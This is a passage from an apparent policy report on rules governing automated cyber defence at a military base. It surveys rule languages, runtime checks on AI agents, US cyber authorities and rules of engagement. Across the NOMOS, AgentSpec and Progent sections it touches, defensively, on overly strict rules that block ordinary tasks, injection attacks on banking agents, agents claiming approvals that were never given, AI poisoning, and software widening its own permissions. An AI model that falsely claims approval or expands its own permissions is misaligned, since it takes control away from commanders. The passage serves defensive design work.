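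The wording of a rule matters most when a label is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes a prohibition, which blocks an action while a condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. "Do not disconnect a machine that has a physical effect" is a prohibition, so a laptop with no label can be disconnected. If the rule is instead the precondition "Disconnect a machine only if the forecast rules out a physical effect", the laptop stays connected until someone checks it. Cautious rules should therefore be written as preconditions wherever possible.

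### Exceptions and conflicts in SLEEC

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a rule language that can handle exceptions. The group, based at the University of York, developed it with lawyers, ethicists and psychologists for robots that work near people. The name SLEEC comes from the initials of the five kinds of requirement. A rule names an event and the required response, and can add a deadline, a fallback if the deadline passes, and exceptions. The base could write a rule for (c) like this:

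```
when RestartProposed then AskCommander within 30 seconds
  unless storeEmpty then RestartController
  unless forecastIncomplete then AskCommander within 30 seconds
```

If several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence. The restart can run at once if the store is empty, but it goes back to the commander if the forecast is incomplete, even when the records show an empty store.

Rules with exceptions and deadlines can contradict one another in ways that are hard to spot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot. One rule requires it to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids the call for several minutes if a person has fallen and refuses help. If the alarm sounds just after the refusal, the robot cannot obey both.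 Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict, because the robot can then still call in time.

The York tools find such conflicts automatically. They translate the rules into a mathematical model that tracks time, and a program called a model checker searches for sequences of events in which two rules cannot both hold. Getir Yaman and colleagues tested this on rules written largely by experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering. A rule is "redundant" if it adds nothing to another rule.

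| Rule set | Rules | Conflicts found | Redundancies found | Rules after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Robot that helps people dress | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The experts confirmed every conflict and redundancy. Some were mundane, such as two experts writing the same rule with different names for the robot's functions. That could easily happen on a base where lawyers, engineers and clinic staff all contribute rules.

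REGARD resolves a conflict between rules only when a proposal triggers it. Suppose one rule requires a restart within a minute when malware approaches the clinic, and another forbids any restart without the commander's approval. REGARD would apply the ban every time, and people might not notice that the first rule never worked. The York tools would reveal the conflict before deployment, so people could decide which rule should take precedence.

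A system can break its rules even when they are consistent. Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked a model of the dressing robot's software against five of its rules, and the software broke one. Its design required a call for support to go through within a minute of a fall, but a rule delayed such calls for two minutes after the user abandoned dressing. An expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict.

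Checking a rule set for conflicts and redundancies took up to 38 minutes on a large server. With deadlines in the rules four times as long, it took up to 5.3 hours, and with deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check for the largest set did not finish within six hours. The base therefore has to check its rules before an attack. The language also does not allow a ban without a time limit, which is awkward for red lines. The base could get around this by letting each proposal expire after ten minutes and forbidding the action for that long, but longer limits slow down the check.

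These tools compare rules in pairs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) examines the whole set, and can also find rules that permit something undesirable or make a necessary function impossible. People first have to list the undesirable outcomes and necessary functions. For the base, the undesirable outcomes could include "the medicine spoils after a restart that nobody approved", and the necessary functions could include "the software can disconnect an infected laptop within a minute".

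### Mission orders as ontologies

REGARD and SLEEC rules deal with individual events, whereas a commander's order may cover an entire operation. The Naval Postgraduate School in California represents such orders as ontologies. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) divides a robot's mission into goals, each of which can end in success, permanent failure, or the robot detecting that continuing would break a constraint. Because the third outcome is separate from failure, the order can prescribe a different next step for it, such as consulting a commander before using lethal force.

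The ontology also records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise. Software can then check that the assigned vehicles can carry out the mission, that they would obey every constraint, and that at least one possible course of events leads to success. The base could adapt these checks to reject a plan to restart the cooling controller if no working sensor measured the store's temperature.

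*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applied the method to four naval scenarios. In the hardest one, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, the force immediately counterattacks with a robot swarm and commits a war crime. In the other, constraints prevent the automatic counterattack and require a human to confirm the identification. Attackers could deceive the base in a similar way by routing their traffic through a hospital's network. A rule that matched only the source address would then identify the hospital as the attacker.

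The scenario illustrates the method but does not measure how often it works. The ontology also leaves out the conditions that show a breach is imminent, so developers have to describe them separately in text and diagrams. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can recognise a coming breach, which for the assessor is the same forecasting problem as before.

Another difficulty is that the ontology language, OWL, treats missing information as unknown. That is appropriate for a breaker with no recorded connection to a ward, since the record may be incomplete. But if a rule requires every release to have an approving commander and the record names none, the software may infer that an unnamed commander approved it. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another standard, SHACL, to avoid such inferences.

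Together, the formats offer most of what the base needs. REGARD refuses by default, which suits the final check on each proposal. SLEEC suits the exceptions, and an ontology can hold the orders and the facts behind the labels. No one appears to have combined them for cyber defence.

### Runtime checks on AI agents

More measurements are available for AI agents, which use language models to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Since 2025, researchers have built many systems that check each action before it runs. Each rule in AgentSpec names a triggering event, conditions to check and an enforcement step. One possible enforcement step is to ask the user for approval, which is the "confirm" option that REGARD lacks.

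NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then checks them with ordinary software. While the agent works, each decision takes microseconds and needs no language model. Yu and colleagues compared it with Progent, a system that generates permissions from each user's request.

| System | Test | Result without the checks | Result with the checks | Effect on useful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
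| AgentSpec | Household robot, ten kinds of hazardous task | It completed 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54% |
| NOMOS | Airline customer service | 66.3% of changes to records broke the policy | 2.6% | Task success held up or improved |
| NOMOS | Retail customer service | 30.8% of changes to records broke the policy | 6.9% | Task success held up or improved |
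| NOMOS | Banking under attack | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | Harmless tasks completed fell from 79% to 71% |
| Progent | Banking under attack | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 5.6% | Harmless tasks completed fell from 79% to 63% |

AgentSpec's perfect score shows only that its language can express known hazards, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples and the rules were tested on new hazards, 96% of the flags were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Newer models would probably do better, but an assessor that missed even a small fraction of that share would be too dangerous to use for physical effects.

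In a test with risky programs, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs it flagged and found that 58 (17%) were harmless. The share of flagged proposals that are harmless would be much larger on the base, where harmful proposals are rare.

Progent failed mostly on requests such as "pay the bill", which did not name the recipient's account. It derived its permissions from the request, so it had no basis for rejecting an account the attacker supplied. NOMOS used the bank's standing policy, which allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. For the same reason, the base's rules should not depend on limits the defence software supplies with its own proposal.

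NOMOS also accepts facts only from tool results and the user, never from the agent itself, so an agent cannot bypass a rule by claiming that somebody has approved an action. Each approval covers one attempt, and a retry needs a new one. Both precautions would suit the assessor, since an attacker might deceive the defence software into reporting that the commander had approved a restart. But attackers can still exploit what the rules permit. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

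### Faulty rules that look correct

Before NOMOS enforces a rule, it checks the rule for structural faults. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules that the language model proposed, and 13% of the retail ones. One proposed rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. Another blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. The base could easily make the same mistake with a rule such as "take no action on the cooling controller until its status is known", which would also block a request for the status.

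Some faults don't show up in the structure. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases. The base could replay past incidents and exercises in the same way, although it would have few records of responses with physical effects.

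A check can also work as designed without addressing the right risk. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, tested a rule engine for university-style networks. It can block high-risk attackers automatically, sends medium-risk cases to an administrator and keeps low-risk ones under observation. It routed all 30 test cases at the boundaries between these levels correctly, and processing an alert took about 33 seconds on average. But it sorts cases mainly by how dangerous the attack is, and the assessor has to sort them by the danger of the response. A severe attack on the clinic would qualify for automatic action under this rule engine, even though the response might still need a commander's approval under the assessor.

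Huynh and colleagues protect listed addresses from automatic blocking. Their system checks the list when an alert arrives and again immediately before acting, in case someone has since added the address. The assessor needs a similar second check, because a patient may move into a room after the forecast but before the breaker opens.

Strict checks can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added four hand-written checks to an airline agent and, according to Yu and colleagues, raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Blocking a wrong change to a booking gave the agent a chance to find the right one. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks on the same family of customer-service tests. It also notes that each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark. The large improvements are therefore evidence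 that well-made rules can work, but they don't reliably show how much such rules would help on a new network.

### Legal terms that resist encoding

All these rules work best with conditions that are true or false. Whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage cannot be looked up in a database, and Stroppa thought no program could encode this kind of qualitative judgment. A rule writer can substitute a measurable proxy, as Calinescu and colleagues do when they use a person's consent to stand for autonomy. But a proxy such as "no more than two civilian injuries" would be wrong in many cases, because the lawful amount of harm depends on what the attack would achieve.

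Fuzzy logic does not remove the difficulty. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) applies it to rules for a care robot, including one that makes an exception if the patient is "highly distressed". A patient can then be highly distressed to degree 0.6, but someone still has to choose the degree at which the robot acts, and choosing that degree for "excessive" means making the legal judgment itself.

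In most cases, the assessor can avoid judging whether civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a response is expected to cause no civilian harm, as is usually the case with blocking an address, the harm cannot be excessive. Any other response waits for the recorded finding that the red lines already require, so the program never has to make the comparison.

This reply is convincing for "excessive", because one end of the scale is easy to recognise, but less so for terms with no obvious safe end. Whether a web server provides an "essential service" may depend on who uses it that week, and a list can be out of date without anyone knowing. The assessor would then treat a hard case as a clear one and let it through. The reply also depends on hard cases being rare. If 5% of 2,000 daily proposals needed a legal judgment, reviewers would spend five hours a day on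 them even at three minutes each, which is little time to assess proportionality.

Some vague requirements can be turned into pass-or-fail checks. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) does this with its requirements for autonomous cyber defence, which it would permit only if people can interrupt an action, recover from it and reconstruct it afterwards, and if the action stays within set bounds. "Recoverable", for example, can mean that a rollback procedure exists and has been tested. An engineer can verify that without settling any legal dispute.

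A language model might give a useful first opinion on the remaining terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal instruments that software evaluates each time an AI agent acts, and treats clauses with exact conditions separately from those that need interpretation. It leaves empirical testing as an open question. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports encouraging results from a language model that applied a security policy, but the model did worse without explicit guidance. The paper also warns that fixed rules give consistent answers, but not necessarily correct ones.

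Under the principle that the stricter rule wins, such a model could safely be used to flag responses that the fixed rules would allow, but not to clear ones they would stop. Its mistakes could then delay a useful response, but they could not weaken the protection that the fixed rules provide.

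## Cyber actions that may run under default rules of engagement

A commander has to decide which permissions to give defence software before an attack begins. O'Donnell and Kraska, in *International Law of Armed Conflict and Computer Network Attack*, trace modern rules of engagement to a similar problem with ships, which lost contact with their governments once they left port. In January 1776 Commodore Esek Hopkins of the Continental Navy received orders to engage British raiders and, if bad weather or an accident prevented that, to use his own best judgment. Defence software also has to act before anyone can advise it, but few commanders would give it Hopkins's discretion. Its default rules therefore list the actions it may take, and a person decides on any others.

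### What a default rule contains

Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry, notes that NATO's definition of rules of engagement covers actions that might seem provocative as well as the use of force. NATO and the EU keep catalogues of sample rules with blanks that planners fill in for each operation. For cyber attacks, O'Donnell and Kraska want commanders to know which tools they may use, under what conditions and for which missions.

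Officers can work with such rules because they notice when circumstances have changed. Software may not notice, so its rules also have to state when an action ends, who hears about it and when the permission lapses. The base might complete the rules for blocking an address and disconnecting a laptop like this:

| Part of the rule | Blocking an address (a) | Disconnecting a laptop (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
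| Permitted action | Drop traffic to and from one outside address | Cut the network connection, without deleting anything |
| Permitted targets | Addresses that no protected service uses, up to 300 an hour | Office laptops that no essential service needs, up to five at once |
| Reversibility | One command lifts the block | An administrator can reconnect the laptop within an hour |
| Duration | 24 hours | Four hours |
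| Notice to a human | Hourly list to the watch officer | Immediate alert to the watch officer and the laptop's user |
| Expiry of the rule | 90 days after approval | 30 days after approval |
| Authority | Base commander | Base commander |

REGARD, the rule format described earlier, has fields for the action and the target but none for duration, expiry or authority. The base would have to add those fields or keep the information in a separate record that the software checks.

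Duration limits how long a single action can last, while expiry limits how long the rule permitting it stays in force. Without an expiry date, a rule can remain in force after the network has changed. If a technician moves the clinic's ventilation software onto an office laptop in March, a rule approved in January may no longer be safe. The 30-day expiry prompts a regular review, although ideally the inventory should trigger one as soon as the laptop's role changes.

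An action is reversible in a useful sense only if people can undo it before anyone suffers. Let d be the longest time the action may last, u the time needed to undo it, and s the time for which the people who depend on the system can manage without it. The rule should then satisfy

d + u ≤ s

Suppose the laptop belongs to a clerk who orders medicine and can manage with paper forms for five hours. Reconnecting the laptop takes up to an hour, so the disconnection may last at most four hours. If finding an administrator at night adds three hours to the reconnection time, the limit falls to one hour.

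The rule also needs to specify what happens when the time is up. The software can lift a block on an address automatically, because it can block the address again if the commands resume. It should not automatically reconnect a laptop that still carries malware. For the laptop, the rule could require the watch officer to decide before the four hours end and the base to give the clerk a clean laptop in the meantime.

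The commander must be told about an action to be able to veto it. An hourly list of blocked addresses is enough if losing access to any one of them for an hour does no harm. Hourly notice would be too slow for a blocked laptop whose user is in the middle of something important, because the user may be the only person who knows that.

### The base's own network and other people's

American policy has distinguished network defence from cyber operations by whether the activity takes place inside the defender's own networks. Dark Reading's *Obama Secret Order Authorizes Cybersecurity Strikebacks* quotes a senior official who told the Washington Post that network defence is "what you're doing inside your own networks" and cyber operations are "stuff outside that space".

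President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in 2012. It defines network defence as protective work done by a system's owner, or with the owner's consent, that involves no unauthorised access to anyone's computer. The directive left network defence to existing rules and concentrated on operations with effects outside government networks.

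Blocking an address (a) is network defence because the base's own firewall drops the traffic. The attackers' machine keeps running and can still contact everyone else. Disconnecting the laptop (b) is also network defence because the base owns it. Both can run automatically under the rules in the table.

Deleting malware from the rented server (d) has an equally defensive purpose, but the base's software would have to enter a computer that belongs to a hosting company in another country. PPD-20 called this kind of action a defensive cyber effects operation. *Active Cyber Defense* (Denning and Strawser, 2017) derives its definition of active cyber defence from air and missile defence, where "active" means direct action against the threat. "Defensive" therefore covers both a firewall and a missile that destroys an aircraft, so a default rule should refer to where the action takes effect.

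Some responses fall in between. PPD-20 had a category for "nonintrusive defensive countermeasures", which affect someone else's system without unauthorised access and do no more than the threat requires. An example might be a server on the base that answers the attackers' connection attempts very slowly to tie up their software. The base could probably automate this, provided that the slow replies would not harm a hospital whose computer the attackers had hijacked.

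Boddens Hosang points out that rules of engagement don't cover ordinary antivirus software used against malware that spreads at random, because a civilian company would do the same. The same reasoning could apply to (a) and (b). The base needs the commander's approval for them mainly because the software might cut off something its own people depend on. Approval for (d) must also take account of another country's sovereignty, so the red lines forbid (d) until someone records a legal basis.

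A base commander probably couldn't supply that basis alone. The software can still prepare the case for (d), including the server's address, its owner and the evidence, and send it to whoever has the authority. It can also ask the hosting company to remove the malware, which requires no intrusion.

### American authority by consequence

PPD-20 assigned authority mainly by how serious an operation's results might be. A department had to get the President's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to its foreign policy, or a serious effect on its economy.

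The last three can follow from an operation that stays within cyberspace. Prescott's separation of physical from cyber effects would not have matched the directive, under which deleting data from a foreign bank might have needed the President's approval while breaking a cheap pump did not. The base's scheme could do something similar by listing a few non-physical consequences and always referring operations that might cause them to a senior person.

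The directive also allowed "emergency cyber actions" without the President's prior approval. A department head with the right authority could order one outside government networks if:

- it was necessary in self-defence to prevent imminent deaths or damage with lasting national impact;
- network defence and law enforcement would be too weak or too slow;
- significant consequences were unlikely;
- it was nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence;
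- its size, scope and duration were limited to what the threat required;
- other departments had been consulted, where practicable.

The department head then had to report it to the President as soon as feasible. A default rule can include the same limits on scope and duration and the same duty to report, because software can check them, but it can't include the finding of necessity, which the department head had to make. An intrusion into a few laptops on one base would hardly have met that condition, so (d) would not have qualified as an emergency.

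PPD-20 required departments to draw up criteria and procedures for responding to persistent attacks, which the President would approve in advance. Responses under them had to use the minimum action necessary and be unlikely to have significant consequences. These criteria and procedures resemble default rules of engagement for actions on other people's networks, except that officials rather than automated checks would have applied them. It is unclear from public documents how much of this work the departments completed.

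These details are public only because of a leak. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) confirmed that the President had signed a classified directive and described its aims in general terms. According to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, The Guardian published the full text on 7 June 2013 after receiving it from Edward Snowden.

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Ney (2020), the Pentagon's top lawyer, explained in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* that the memorandum lets the President delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for urgent military operations in cyberspace. The Pentagon could then authorise operations without White House approval, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to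 scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, MeriTalk reported in *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. The text is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell which consequences, if any, still require the President's approval.

The delegation made operations easier to approve. In April 2025 Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of US Cyber Command, told senators that the process had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold", according to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*. He was describing capacity, not how often the operations worked or went wrong. Some delays remained. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that an operation could stall on a night or weekend because civilian agencies had to be consulted and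 their staff were at home. Pre-approved rules would reduce such delays more than faster software would.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argued that the emphasis on speed neglected other risks, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*. He said a country might believe the United States had violated its sovereignty while pursuing somebody else, and other states might treat American conduct as a precedent. Both risks apply to (d), and neither applies to (a).

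By November 2022 officials had sent President Biden a revised NSPM-13 that kept most of the Pentagon's authority. It would have given the White House earlier notice of plans and other agencies a formal way to object, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. In May 2025 Katie Sutton, nominated to run the Pentagon's cyber policy, told senators that the 2018 authorities needed another look because attacks were speeding up and AI was arriving. The government appears not to have announced a military successor since then. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) has a similar number but belongs to a newer series and covers the protection of the government's own national security systems.

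On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies conduct cyber operations under government control against foreign criminal groups, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The memorandum gives companies no right to hack back on their own initiative, as Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains.

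Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), two programme directors must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack. A company must stop if its operation exceeds the approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States. It must also notify the government at once if it comes to believe an approved operation may have a prohibited outcome.

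| Policy | Who may approve operations outside government networks | What lies beyond that authority | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPD-20 (2012) | Departments with the necessary authority | Operations likely to have significant consequences, which went to the President | Full text, through a leak |
| NSPM-13 (2018) | The Secretary of Defense, under delegated authority | Unknown | Summaries by officials and journalists |
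| Memorandum on cybercrime (2026) | Two programme directors | Likely death, serious injury, use of force or armed attack | Main text, but not the classified annex |

The 2026 list is shorter than the 2012 one. Damage to property counts only if it is serious enough to be a use of force, and economic or diplomatic harm doesn't count by itself. However, the memorandum creates no automatic tier, since two officials have to consider every operation. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings that the programme could cause escalation or lead to operations based on mistaken attribution.

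American law adds a condition to (d) if the base is American. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, describes a 2018 statute, Section 1642, that authorises Cyber Command to act "in foreign cyberspace" against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The President and Secretary of Defense, or their deputies, must first find that the country is conducting an active and systematic campaign of attacks. Chesney thinks the President can also act without the statute in many other cases. Neither the statute nor this broader presidential power permits a base's software to choose a foreign server by itself.

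### Three tests for an automated response

In 2013, the philosopher David Danks and the psycholinguist Joseph Danks proposed three tests for whether an automated response is morally permissible. A response that fails any of them should not run automatically, and one that passes all three may still be unacceptable.

The attribution test checks whether the defender knows enough about who is responsible, and how much is enough depends on the response. To block an address, the base needs to know that the address is sending commands to infected machines, but not who is behind it. To disconnect the laptop, it needs to know only that the laptop is infected. To delete files from the rented server, it needs to know much more, including whose server it is and who else uses it.

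The chain reaction test concerns what the response might set off. If both sides automate their responses, one side's response can trigger the other's, and the exchange may escalate before anyone on either side has read the first alert. Breaking into the attackers' server might cause their software to retaliate, while disconnecting a laptop gives it nothing to retaliate against.

The projection bias test is less obvious. People tend to attribute their own beliefs and wishes to others, so a defender may see a deletion as a measured reply while the other side sees it as the start of an attack. People also misjudge their own future wishes. Shoppers who buy winter jackets on very cold days return them more often, and in one study only about 70% of older adults' choices about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same from one year to the next. An officer who approves a response in calm conditions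 is likewise guessing what a commander will want during an attack. David Danks told Carnegie Mellon University that people "have to know what they will want to do in a crisis" because there will be no time to deliberate.

On this argument, defensive responses almost always pass all three tests, while offensive ones raise problems of chain reactions and projection bias. Cases in the middle depend on their details. For example, if the base's software copied files from the attackers' server without changing anything, the attribution problem would be smaller than if it deleted them, but the server's owner might still interpret the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

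The tests give good reasons to treat (a) and (b) differently from (d), but they do little to protect the people on the base. Disconnecting the laptop that runs the clinic's ventilation needs no attribution, provokes no enemy and is what the base wanted to do when it wrote the rule, so it would pass the tests but could still hurt a patient. The assessor's forecast is therefore needed as well as the tests.

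Attribution can also matter more for defence than the argument implies. If the base's automatic response is predictable, attackers can make their commands appear to come from the address of the clinic's blood laboratory and so trick the base into blocking its own laboratory. The list of protected services in the first default rule is partly meant to prevent this.

Evidence on chain reactions is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that cyber operations tend to be self-limiting, because it takes time to attribute an attack and to prepare a reply, which requires a suitable tool and access to a suitable target. AI agents weaken that argument by shortening preparation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that a faster tempo could make accidental escalation harder to contain.

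Danks and Danks also doubted that anyone could state the justification a response needs as a probability. Too many factors matter, and a very slightly lower threshold will always seem just as acceptable as the one proposed. But one could say the same about speed limits, which make drivers safer even though the exact number is partly arbitrary.

### When cyber-only actions hurt people

The strongest case against the automatic tier is that losing data or a service can injure people without physically damaging anything. Suppose the software deletes an infected database that holds the clinic's allergy records. The deletion has no physical effect that day, but three weeks later a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose allergy is no longer on file.

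Reversibility doesn't fully settle which cyber actions may run under default rules of engagement. In *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities*, Carvelli (2018), an army engineer, proposed that American leaders approve a menu of reversible cyber attacks that field commanders could then use without asking. The menu included flooding a website with traffic, encrypting or scrambling an enemy's software in a way the attacker could later undo, and making undamaged systems appear damaged. Carvelli noted that a commander could get approval to bomb a building in minutes but might wait days for permission to disable a router inside it.

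One of Carvelli's examples was to encrypt systems at North Korea's two oil refineries, which would interrupt the fuel supply for military vehicles and disrupt food production until the United States decrypted the systems. Carvelli called such attacks temporary and nondestructive. An action's effects are reversible only if its consequences are, and the consequences usually take longer to show. Decrypting the systems would restore the software, but it couldn't bring back a harvest that farmers missed for lack of diesel or undo the hunger people suffered in the meantime.

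The scheme partly addresses this problem by defining a cyber-only action by its expected effects, including indirect ones, so neither deleting the only copy of the allergy records nor the refinery attack would qualify. Ney described a similar inquiry for American operations, in which lawyers ask what the target system is used for, which people or processes depend on it, and whether any of them are civilians or public services.

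This reply moves the problem into the forecast. A definition can't protect a patient if nobody knew that the database held allergy records, or if the harm is so delayed and indirect that the dependency graph doesn't contain it. The base therefore needs some extra red lines that work without a complete forecast:

- the software may not delete or encrypt data unless a tested copy exists;
- it may not act on a machine whose purpose is missing from the inventory;
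- it may not block an address that a protected service shares, as many websites at one hosting company do;
- it may not exceed the rule's limits on duration and number of targets, even when each action looks safe.

These lines add review time. Suppose that among the 2,000 proposals a day, 40 would delete data without a tested copy, 60 concern machines with incomplete entries and 20 would block a shared address. Reviewing these 120 extra flags at three minutes each would take six hours a day, on top of the almost eleven hours in the earlier example.

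The base can avoid most of that review. If the software quarantines infected files instead of deleting them, the first 40 flags disappear. If staff complete the inventory, the next 60 disappear too. The shared addresses would still take an hour of review a day. But quarantined malware takes up storage and someone could release it by mistake, and someone has to keep the inventory current. These changes shift work from reviewers to administrators, which is probably an improvement because administrators can do it before an attack.

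Even then, actions in the automatic tier won't be harmless. At best, they will do less harm on average than waiting for a person would, which is the standard the referral rule uses.

### How far the US Army has gone

The US Army is the best public example of a force deciding what its software may do on its own. In 2026 it held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command. The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war and an enemy's AI was launching repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

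The exercise was a seminar in which executives offered suggestions and officers questioned them, so it produced opinions about autonomy but no measurements. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested afterwards that the amount of human involvement might vary, with more appetite for risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, asked staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents.

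Eubank's command had set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build such agents. The task force had eight to ten members and produced trained agents in about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command soon had 17 agent-based teams searching the Defense Department's network every day. Eubank said humans remained responsible for all risk and that no agent was allowed to accept risk on its own behalf.

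MeriTalk (2026) reported that by October the work had expanded to a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, with tasks in defence, attack and running the network. Eubank told an Army conference on 12 October that all work still had "a human in the loop". According to Ceder of Military Times, a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised.

It isn't clear how closely humans check the agents' work. Eubank described agent teams that report to human teams every day, and an agent that did six months of an analyst's work in two days. If a person reviewed all that work at an analyst's normal pace, most of the time saved would be lost. A daily check works for a report, which does no harm while it waits to be read, but if an agent disconnects a laptop by mistake, people might not notice until the next morning. A commander who hears that a human is "in the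 loop" should find out whether that person approves each action, can veto it while it runs, or reads about it later.

Through Project Griffin, the Army is also buying software to detect malicious activity on its networks and respond automatically within limits that a human operator has set, much as the automatic tier would. More than 100 companies submitted proposals. Pugh said on 12 October that the Army expected to announce two awards on 16 October, both focused on responding to such activity. The operator's limits matter more to the scheme than the choice of companies, but the Army has described them only in general terms.

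There is political pressure to widen the default rules of engagement. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to adopt AI agents rapidly for defence and disruption. The Just Security article, by contrast, recommends requiring senior executive approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations that use highly autonomous agents, which would keep the most dangerous uses out of any automatic tier.

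### Moving actions between tiers

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, has described automating its cyber defence in stages. Brian Hermann, who is responsible for its cyber programmes, wants to automate 75% to 80% of what a defensive operator does each day, MeriTalk reported. At first, people would review and approve response rules written by AI. Later, some of those rules could take effect as soon as the software proposed them. Hermann said the Pentagon wasn't ready to do this at scale, partly because an enemy might poison the AI and so control its responses.

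The second step, letting rules written by the software take effect at once, is a larger change than it may appear. When a person approves a rule and software applies it, the person still determines what the software may do. If the software's own rules take effect at once, it can widen its own permissions, and the "authority" entry in the default rule becomes meaningless. The base could safely let new rules take effect immediately if they only narrow a permission or add an address to an approved kind of block. Any rule that adds a new kind of action or target would need approval from the person who approved the original.

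Before moving an action from the commander tier to the automatic tier, the board should have a record of cases in which people approved it and nothing went wrong. As the earlier calculation showed, ruling out even rare harm can take tens of thousands of runs, so only frequent actions such as (a) and perhaps (b) can qualify this way. For less frequent actions, the board can borrow from PPD-20, which required policy decisions to include their reasons so that they could guide later proposals with the same risks. If a commander releases the same kind of response ten times and records why each time, the board can draft most of the default rule from those reasons.

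Eubank said that when the Army's agents make a mistake, they are taught the right way and then go back to retrain. That is sensible, but a retrained agent may behave differently in cases it used to handle well, so its earlier successes are weaker evidence of how it will perform. After each retraining, the base could require approval again for a trial period, at least for actions that would cause serious trouble if they went wrong.

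Removing an action from the default rules should be quicker than adding it. A watch officer who sees one harmful disconnection should be able to suspend the rule for (b) at once, without convening a board. The software can also suspend a rule when its expiry date passes, its undo command fails a test or the inventory shows that a target's role has changed.

Narrow rules can be dangerous too. O'Donnell and Kraska recount that before a 1981 naval operation off Libya, orders kept Navy pilots from responding to signs of hostile intent, although the rules of engagement permitted it. In Beirut in 1983, a local commander's reading of the rules led to orders for Marine sentries to keep their magazines in their pouches, and the sentries were following those orders when a bomber attacked the Marines' building. A watch officer who suspends automatic disconnection may similarly leave the base exposed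 to the next intrusion. The suspension should therefore alert whoever approved the rule and lapse after a few hours unless that person extends it.

The Army's continuum would widen the tier in wartime. The referral rule partly supports this, because delay does more harm when attacks are frequent. But forecasts are least reliable then, because a large attack will expose many hidden links like the one between the cooling controller and the file server. A commander under pressure may also approve permissions that nobody would have accepted a week earlier.

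The base could prepare a second set of default rules for wartime and test it in exercises during peacetime. The wartime set might allow the software to disconnect 50 laptops at once instead of five, or to isolate a whole office network for an hour. It would leave (c), (d) and (e) unchanged. The commander would activate the wartime set, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the commander renewed it. The number of alarms should not activate it, since an attacker can produce enough alarms to reach any threshold.

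## Physical effects and the commander's decision

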